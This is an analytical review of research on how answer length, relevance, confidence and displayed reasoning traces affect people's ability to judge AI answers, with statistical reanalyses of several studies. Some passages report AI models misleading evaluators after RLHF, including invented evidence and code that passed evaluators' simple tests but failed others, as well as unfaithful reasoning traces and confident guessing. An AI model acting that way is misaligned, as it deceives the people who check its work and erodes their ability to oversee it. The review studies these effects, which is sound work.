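In an experiment, researchers decide how many of the long or confident answers are wrong, but in ordinary use this depends on the model and the question. To find out how well features such as length and confidence indicate correctness in ordinary use, researchers have to collect real answers, grade them and see which features are more common in the correct ones. People's preferences also matter, because training a model on them can change how often its answers have these features.

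### Relevance and length in answers about law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 737 questions that needed a written answer. Two AI judges compared each of the 11,055 answers with an expert-written one and scored its correctness from 0 to 1. An AI judge also scored relevancy, meaning how directly an answer addressed the question, whether or not it was correct.

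The paper treats relevancy as a sign of fluency, but an answer can be on topic and still hard to read. Even so, a novice can notice whether an answer is relevant without knowing any law. One question asked which magistrate wrote a 2024 ruling on the use of AI in courts. An answer that names the wrong magistrate is still fully relevant, and the models' average correctness on this question was 0.07.

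The last column of the table uses standard bell-curve assumptions to convert each correlation into a percentage. This is how often the more relevant or the longer of two randomly chosen answers would also be the more correct one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Feature | Correlation with correctness | Chance of choosing the more correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevancy, all answers | 0.08 | 53% |
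| Relevancy, model where it was least informative | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevancy, model where it was most informative | 0.25 | 58% |
| Length, all answers | 0.21 | 57% |

Relevancy was a poor guide to correctness partly because almost every answer had it. The models' average relevancy scores ranged only from 0.73 to 0.82, and a cue that is equally common in right and wrong answers adds nothing in the log-odds model. The paper's abstract highlights a correlation of −0.46 between relevancy and correctness across the 15 models, which suggests that models with more relevant-sounding answers tended to be less correct. With so few models, that could be chance (*p* = 0.08).

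Length did better, but the scoring favored it. Most of the correctness score comes from a measure called F1:

F1 = correct claims / [correct claims + ½ × (false claims + missing claims)].

Suppose the expert's answer makes four points. A short answer that makes one of them and says nothing else scores 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40. A longer answer that makes three of them and adds two false claims scores 3/(3 + 1.5), or 0.67. A client who acted on the false claims might have been better off with the short answer.

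Answers to case studies averaged 308 words, compared with 91 for narrower questions, and every model scored higher on the case studies. Stronger models also tended to write more. The correlation of 0.21 reflects these differences between questions and models, so readers can probably infer less from the length of a single answer from a single model. In the reasoning models described earlier, wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones.

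Ease of reading was no better a guide to correctness. Models with denser prose seemed to be more correct, but the link was no longer significant once Manrique and colleagues controlled for length. The experts' answers were somewhat easier to read than the models', especially on the simplest questions.

Legal citations can also make an answer look well supported. On a sample of 350 questions, an AI judge found that 53.2% of the citations were correct, 45.2% pointed to the wrong law and 1.6% pointed to a law that does not exist. Similar-looking citations varied in reliability by model, from 90.3% correct for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but a comparison with human scores found that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

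The best model's average correctness score of 0.451 measures overlap with the expert's answer, not the share of answers that were right, so the low scores do not mean that most answers were useless. The AI judge rated only 8.8% of a sample of answers as useful to a practicing lawyer, while a legal team rated 41.8% of the same answers as useful. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

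### What a plain answer is worth

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses factual questions in fields such as law, health and software to measure how often models guess rather than decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort each had a rate of 4%.

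These rates determine how much a reader should infer from a model answering at all. If a model always answers when it has the correct answer, and partial answers count as declining to answer, then GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.7 times (1/0.59) as likely to answer when it has the correct answer as when it doesn't. For Gemini 4 Argon, the ratio is 25 (1/0.04). A reader who was 50% sure that the model had the correct answer should become 63% sure after GPT-6.2 Astra answers and 96% sure after Gemini 4 Argon does, even if the two answers read identically.

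A low guessing rate does not mean that a model is accurate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its responses were wrong and 9% were partial answers or refusals. It therefore guessed in slightly more than half of the cases it didn't get right, but its accuracy was high enough that about 87% of its full answers were correct.

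The rate can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. That test used an older set of questions, so the 51% isn't comparable with the later model's 59%. Someone who had learned from the older model to ignore plain answers would have been too skeptical of the new one.

These figures don't measure tone, which requires a separate count of hedges and certainty markers. A guess can raise a model's hallucination rate even when it is phrased tentatively. The questions also test factual recall, so the rates may not apply to explanations of a physics problem or a diagnosis.

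### How training can amplify a mild preference

When developers train a model on human preferences, they usually start by fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. This second model gives each answer a score *r*, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / [1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A)].

They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

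Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. An accurate reward model would give the longer answer a reward that is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. Perfect training would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With a *β* of 0.1, the odds of the longer answer would rise by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that originally wrote the long and short answers equally often would then write the long one 88% of the time. With a *β* of 0.05, it would do so 98% of the time.

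Correct answers also score higher if raters can recognize them. But a model can lengthen any answer, even when it can't work out the correct one. When raters are novices, correctness may also add little to the score.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during training. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. This raises doubts about the evaluations as well as the training, because judges who also like long answers would record an improvement whether or not the answers were better in other ways.

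Penalizing length could also make a model's answers sound more certain, because the model may drop hedges along with other words, as happened with the Korean model described earlier.

### Separating length from content in rankings

Public rankings of models have the same problem as reward models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A model can win votes because its answers are better or because they are longer. If its answers vary in length, a regression can estimate how much quality and length each contribute.

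Suppose models X and Y meet in 1,000 comparisons, and X usually writes more.

| Comparison | Number | Won by X |
|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 800 | 440 (55%) |
| X's answer is shorter | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 510 (51%) |

X wins slightly more often overall. The regression assumes that the log odds of X winning are *s* + *g* when its answer is longer and *s* − *g* when it is shorter, where *s* is X's advantage in content and *g* is the effect of length. The log odds are 0.20 in the first row and −0.62 in the second, so

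*g* = (0.20 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.41

*s* = (0.20 − 0.62) / 2 = −0.21.

An *s* of −0.21 means that X would win only 45% of comparisons if the answers were equally long, so Y moves ahead of X after the adjustment. A real ranking uses how much longer one answer is, not just which one is longer, and estimates the scores of many models at once.

In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) used a regression on Chatbot Arena votes to adjust model rankings for response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models that had ranked surprisingly high, such as GPT-4o mini, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

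The adjustment does not show that voters were wrong to choose long answers. A longer answer may cover an exception the shorter one leaves out, or show a calculation the reader can check. When such content makes an answer longer, the regression treats the votes it wins as an effect of length. The adjustment can therefore penalize a model for being thorough, and the model's correct rank may lie between its raw and adjusted ranks.

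Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by scoring presentation and content separately. AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce business documents such as memos and spreadsheets, does this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 293 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon for presentation and 120 points higher for analytical quality. On the standard Elo scale, Carbon should win about 84% of comparisons with Argon on presentation and 67% on analysis. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on analysis but lower on presentation. Someone who judged these two OpenAI models by the look of their documents could have wrongly concluded that the older model was better at analysis.

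### When the raters are experts

Fewer studies examine whether experts reward length, fluency and confident tone less. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, in which only 28% of the studies used domain experts.

In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% verbose. They then showed 12 programmers some of these answers alongside human-written ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and polished language, and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time.

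The programmers preferred the human answers in most cases, although these results are often used to show that style fools programmers. Their preferences are also a separate result from their error detection, because someone can prefer a thorough answer while knowing that one line of its code is wrong, or miss an error in an answer they dislike. The study had no group of novices, so it can't show whether knowing how to program made the longer answers less appealing.

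In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write responses that varied in assertiveness, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers tended to miss more factual errors when a response was assertive. But the researchers were probably more careful as well as better informed, so the difference between the two groups may come from effort rather than knowledge.

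People who know how to do a task can still become worse at judging a model's answers after the model has been trained on human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether answers to programming problems and questions about a long text were correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task.

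This experiment measured what people believed was correct, so it is better evidence of overreliance than a count of preferences. However, surface cues may not have caused the change. On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed others. The programmers were accepting less fluent answers, which suggests that training had favored code that got past gaps in their checks.

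More recent work suggests that experts can prefer AI answers even in their own field. Manrique and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which 16 American law professors rated short answers without knowing who wrote them, and preferred the language models' answers to their peers'. The professors could check much of the content, so their preference may reflect the quality of the answers. The study does show that expertise does not make people dislike the way models write enough to outweigh an answer's other qualities.

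Experts may also notice different errors, as well as more of them. In the first part of their project, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists write 68 questions about their own papers. The scientists and a specialist in language technology then labeled the errors in a model's answers. They shared 20 of the 49 kinds of label, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist. One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones. The specialist noted that it lacked important details, while the scientist saw that it had skipped the main earlier test and so got the order of events wrong. A novice could have guessed that a short answer was incomplete, but not that it had left out this test.

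### Ten scientists and their own papers

For the second part, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten other scientists and engineers at a NASA research center, with 10 to 45 years of experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. A small open model, Mixtral 8x7B, answered the questions using passages from the papers. The scientists thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time.

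Ten people who read a model's answers about papers they had written did not seem impressed by length. Eight complained without prompting that the answers were wordy or repetitive, and all ten found places where the model had misunderstood a paper. One had asked how diffractive optics are made but received a mostly true account of what they are and what they are used for.

Only one of the same ten scientists set out to check whether the citations were correct, although the model often invented parts of them. Another happened to notice an error because it was in their own name. The researchers suggest that the scientists were not used to models inventing citations and had little time to look up the details.

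Checking a citation also takes different knowledge from checking the science. An engineer can see from memory that an answer gets the physics wrong, but few people remember the page numbers and identification codes of the papers they cite. Even a paper's author is close to a novice on those details until they look them up. An expert could therefore catch an answer's scientific errors but miss a fake reference that looks real.

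After reading freely, the scientists went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about possible errors. Many more of them then found problems with citations (eight in the published table, though only five in the text). Some of the improvement may have come from extra time with the answers, because the list always came second. Several scientists also found using the list tiring. The study shows that people with the relevant knowledge can miss errors they would find if told where to look, but with ten participants and a model far weaker than current ones, it can't show how often experts in general overlook a false citation.

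The scientists also disagreed about detail and uncertainty in the model's answers. Some asked for full technical information, while others found the same level of detail verbose and preferred a summary. Some valued being told that the model couldn't answer, but others found this frustrating when they had expected a definite reply.

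## Whether displays of model reasoning inform or persuade

Many AI products show an account of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Scientists reading about their own papers can check this account against what they remember, but most users have no comparable way to check it.

### What users see in late 2026

According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers, users never see a Claude model's raw reasoning trace. A different model summarizes the trace, and with Anthropic's newest models the summary is also hidden unless a developer requests it. Developers can instead request short progress updates, which some models write between actions such as editing a file.

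OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and separate "commentary" messages that report what the model is about to do. Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers only summaries, but DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the trace itself with the answer. These guides are for companies that build products on the models, and those companies decide how much of the text to show users.

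A summary can be useful when its steps are easy to check. Anthropic gives an example that uses three divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) to find that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Anyone with a calculator can confirm each line. But OpenAI estimates that a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a short summary of one must leave out most of the steps. Readers may not notice the gaps, since most people in Park and colleagues' experiment overlooked a missing step.

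Some apps may show text unrelated to the model's reasoning. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes having another model write "fake" reasoning for the interface whenever the real summary comes back empty. This is only an anecdote, but users of that app would have no way to tell the fake reasoning from a real summary.

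Less reasoning may also be available to display. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), Astra does more of its thinking out of human view than earlier models did.

### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation behind an answer

Even a complete trace can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but never appears in the trace, the trace has left out a cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, while the written reasoning was misleading about where the answers came from.

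*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also describes traces that contain an error which the model later corrects without the trace showing the correction. In multi-step mathematics problems, a model can reach the right answer from memory despite a false step in the trace. An expert who finds that step has good reason to doubt the answer, even though it is correct.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined how early in a reasoning trace the model's final answer becomes predictable. It compared probes, which predict the answer from the model's internal activity, with a monitor that read only the text. On easier questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, long before the monitor could. The paper's measure of this difference for DeepSeek R1 was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions. *Legibility is Not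 Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

A trace is therefore most likely to record the model's actual reasoning when the problem is hard, which is also when novices are least able to check it. But a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need a faithful record. A proof is valid if every step holds, even if the model wrote it after choosing its answer, and a trace can faithfully record bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether a display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

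### Five displays of the same answers

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each person judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, four of which it had got wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation giving arguments for and against it.

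The paper reports accuracy and recall, which is another name for the acceptance rate for right answers (*r*). Because half the answers were right, these two figures also give the acceptance rate for wrong answers:

*w* = 1 + *r* − 2 × accuracy.

With a trace, for example, *w* is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
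|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper also publishes acceptance rates directly. These differ by up to 1.4 points from the figures given here, probably because they include a few more participants. By the published rates, participants accepted 54% of wrong answers whether they saw a trace or the answer alone.

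In a study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with traces and with two-sided explanations. Their discrimination scores (*d′*) were 0.58 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided explanations and 0.19 with the answer alone. A trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination, but these figures don't support that conclusion about traces.

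The trace and the two-sided explanation differed mainly in how readily people accepted answers. The threshold *c* was −0.42 with a trace and −0.19 with a two-sided explanation, close to the −0.18 with the answer alone. One-sided explanations fit the conclusion somewhat better because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

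All these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error is about 5 points for each acceptance rate and about 7 for the difference between two groups. The 95% interval for the effect on acceptance of wrong answers runs from about −12 to 16 points for traces and from −20 to 7 for two-sided explanations. The clearest result is that traces raised acceptance of right answers, with an interval of 2 to 28 points. Each display raised accuracy by 6.6 points, but with an interval of about −3 to 16.

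Even these intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every judgment as independent. Each person judged eight answers, and half of the wrong-answer judgments in every group concerned the same two problems. The experiment therefore can't establish whether traces inform readers or only persuade them, or whether two-sided explanations do better.

The study also can't separate the effect of a display's content from the effect of its length. The researchers limited summaries and one-sided explanations to 250 words, allowed 250 words for each side of a two-sided explanation, and set no such limit for traces. The trace was the least fluent display, but people accepted more answers with it than with the summary (64.5% compared with 58.5%). The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, fluency can't explain it, but length or the appearance of hard work might.

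### Which explanations people found helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes to 83% of the one-sided explanations, although the model that wrote these had never seen R1's work. Traces, the only display taken directly from what R1 wrote before its answer, had the lowest rate, at 56.5%.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. For summaries, the figures were 48% and 53%. A confusing trace may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and a summary may partly hide that sign. Both differences could be due to chance, however, and people may have called a trace unhelpful because they already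 doubted the answer.

### False trust is not the same as accepting wrong answers

Palod and colleagues' main measure, which they call false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It appears in the last column of the table. Overreliance is about the share of wrong answers that people accept. With *p* again standing for the share of the AI's answers that are right, the two are related by

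false trust = (1 − *p*) × *w* / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*].

The share of wrong answers people accept and their false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can move in opposite directions. People who read one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower because their acceptance of right answers was higher by a larger proportion. False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept accepting 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, but the AI were right 90% of the time instead of 50%, their false trust would fall from 44% to 8% without any improvement in their judgment.

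The paper's account of false trust is inconsistent. According to its introduction, traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, and according to its discussion, only two-sided explanations reduced it. By the paper's definition and published figures, all four displays reduced it.

### Readers who knew how to solve the problem

The table splits the share of correct judgments by participants' own ratings of how familiar each problem was.

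| What participants saw | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no explanation. They did worst with the trace and the two-sided explanation, which were the best displays overall. Perhaps the extra arguments talked some of them out of a correct judgment. But an accuracy of 61.5% could mean 8 correct judgments out of 13, or 16 out of 26, so a few people could account for the drop. Unlike the others, these participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the groups differed in more than knowledge.

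Everyone else did better with any of the displays than with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues favor two-sided explanations for people who can't solve a problem, but in that group accuracy was slightly higher with traces than with two-sided explanations, and false trust was lower (43.9% compared with 45.9%).

### What radiologists gained from step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a larger experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and could check much of what they read. Each radiologist read a short description and one or two scans for each of 20 real cases, then typed a diagnosis in their own words, making 2,020 assessments in all.

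One group of radiologists worked without AI, and another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. The rest saw either a differential diagnosis listing five possibilities in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The range in the table reflects whether the explanation that came with a wrong diagnosis was correct.

| Type of advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed | Average length |
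|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% | 63 words |
| Differential diagnosis | +2.5 points | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% | 209 words |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% | 189 words |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the bare answer by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer.

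At least 5 points of the 7.2-point gain came from cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only an answer. When it was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis at least 90.8% of the time with the reasoning and at most 90.1% of the time without it. Multiplying these rates by GPT-4's accuracy shows that radiologists matched a correct GPT-4 diagnosis in at least 72.6% of all cases with the reasoning and at most 67.6% without it.

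The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's varying accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.7 compared with the bare answer (*p* = .016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare answer.

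That second check was weak. The percentages imply that it used only eight cases, and radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right, which left little room for improvement. With scores that high, GPT-4 was probably right on most or all of the eight, so the check can't show much about catching errors.

Length alone doesn't explain the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because the differential diagnoses were slightly longer and produced no clear gain. The differential diagnosis also looks more balanced than it is. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4's list omitted melanoma. It put metastatic carcinoma first, as the "best fit", and gave reasons why each of the other four possibilities was less likely. A list that gives reasons against every alternative is close to a one-sided explanation of its first entry, which might explain why radiologists followed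 so many wrong differential diagnoses. But the wrong diagnoses in each format came from partly different cases, so some may have been harder to reject.

Specialists seemed to benefit too. On cases in their own specialty, step-by-step reasoning was associated with a gain of 13.0 points over no AI, compared with 7.9 points for the answer alone. There were no novices for comparison. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so showing its reasoning could help simply by getting them to accept more of its correct answers.

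The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed from format to format. As in Palod and colleagues' experiment, a satisfaction survey would have been a poor way to choose a display.

### Choosing a display

An explanation is most likely to inform people when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which easily digestible explanations reduced overreliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites other studies in which explanations alone did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Both findings make sense if the explanations differed in how much they helped people check. The three divisions in Anthropic's example are fluent and easy to verify, but a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar drug may be no easier to verify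 than a clumsy one.

Two-sided explanations make people more cautious. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which arguments against an AI's answer reduced overreliance compared with arguments for it. The cost is that people also reject more right answers. In Palod and colleagues' figures, replacing a trace with a two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 8.3 points. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the replacement is worthwhile only when

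*k* × (1 − *p*) > *p*.

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, *k* has to be more than 9. It might be that high for a drug dose but not for a trivia question. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing counterarguments only when a user's trust is high, which could limit the harm if the system can detect high trust reliably.

The arguments against an answer also have to be good. When R1 correctly solved the integral, the case against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A novice may not be able to tell these from mistakes R1 actually made.

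Developers can also ask people for their own judgment before showing the AI's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes work by Buçinca and colleagues on making people think for themselves, which reduced overreliance but often lowered usability and satisfaction. The evidence on timing is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy whether people gave their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians more if they received them before forming a hypothesis. Answering first seems most useful to people who have a reasonable chance of being right, because a novice's first answer may be only a guess.

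Steyvers and colleagues' simulations suggested that matching the wording to the model's confidence gives novices information they can use without knowing the subject. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but written explanations made no significant difference. People still tended to follow some wrong advice. This method also requires a confidence measure that predicts errors.

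In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with sources, but most never clicked on one. Invented sources could therefore lead people to accept more wrong answers. A product could check that each source exists and supports the claim beside it before showing the link, though this would take time and computing power.

There is some reason to give experts and novices different displays, but not enough evidence to say which display each group should get. The most knowledgeable readers in Palod and colleagues' study did best with the answer alone, while the radiologists did best with detailed reasoning. An app would also need a way to identify who can check a particular answer. One option is to show the answer with a short, checkable reason and let readers open the full reasoning. Researchers would need to test whether the people who open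 it are the ones who can use it.

### How to test a display

A test should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers and report the acceptance rate for each. Developers can then put both rates into the accuracy formula, with *p* set to their own model's accuracy. With an even split, people may notice that the AI is often wrong and become warier than they would be with a better model. Withholding feedback until the end should reduce this.

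The wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, shown with the reasoning it produced. Planted errors are easier to control but may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

One control group should see only the answers, and another should see uninformative text as long as the real display. For the cart problem, this text could define momentum and describe the collision without giving a reason to prefer any answer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used such a placebo with language models as the judges. The models were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, and the differences were not significant. Human readers could respond differently.

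The following hypothetical results show why both control groups matter.

| What participants see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Uninformative text | 68% | 58% | 10 points |
| Real reasoning | 78% | 58% | 20 points |

Here the uninformative text raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by 8 points each, so having more to read persuades people without informing them. The real reasoning has the same effect on wrong answers but raises acceptance of right ones by another 10 points, so its content is informative. Without the middle row, researchers could not tell whether people accepted more wrong answers because of the model's arguments or because of the amount of text.

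Researchers should also report results separately for experts and novices. Having participants solve each problem before they see the model's reasoning helps to sort them, but it changes the test because they then read that reasoning with their own answer in mind. Researchers could instead measure knowledge with a separate set of similar problems, or have only half the participants answer first and compare the two halves.

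Such a test needs far more people than Palod and colleagues had. Detecting a 10-point change in the difference between the two acceptance rates takes about 784 judgments of right answers and 784 of wrong ones for each display, under the assumptions used earlier for experts and novices. If each person judges eight answers, that is 196 people per display at each level of expertise, or 1,176 for three displays and two levels. Experts are harder to recruit, but 79 per display would be enough if each judged 20 answers, as the radiologists did.
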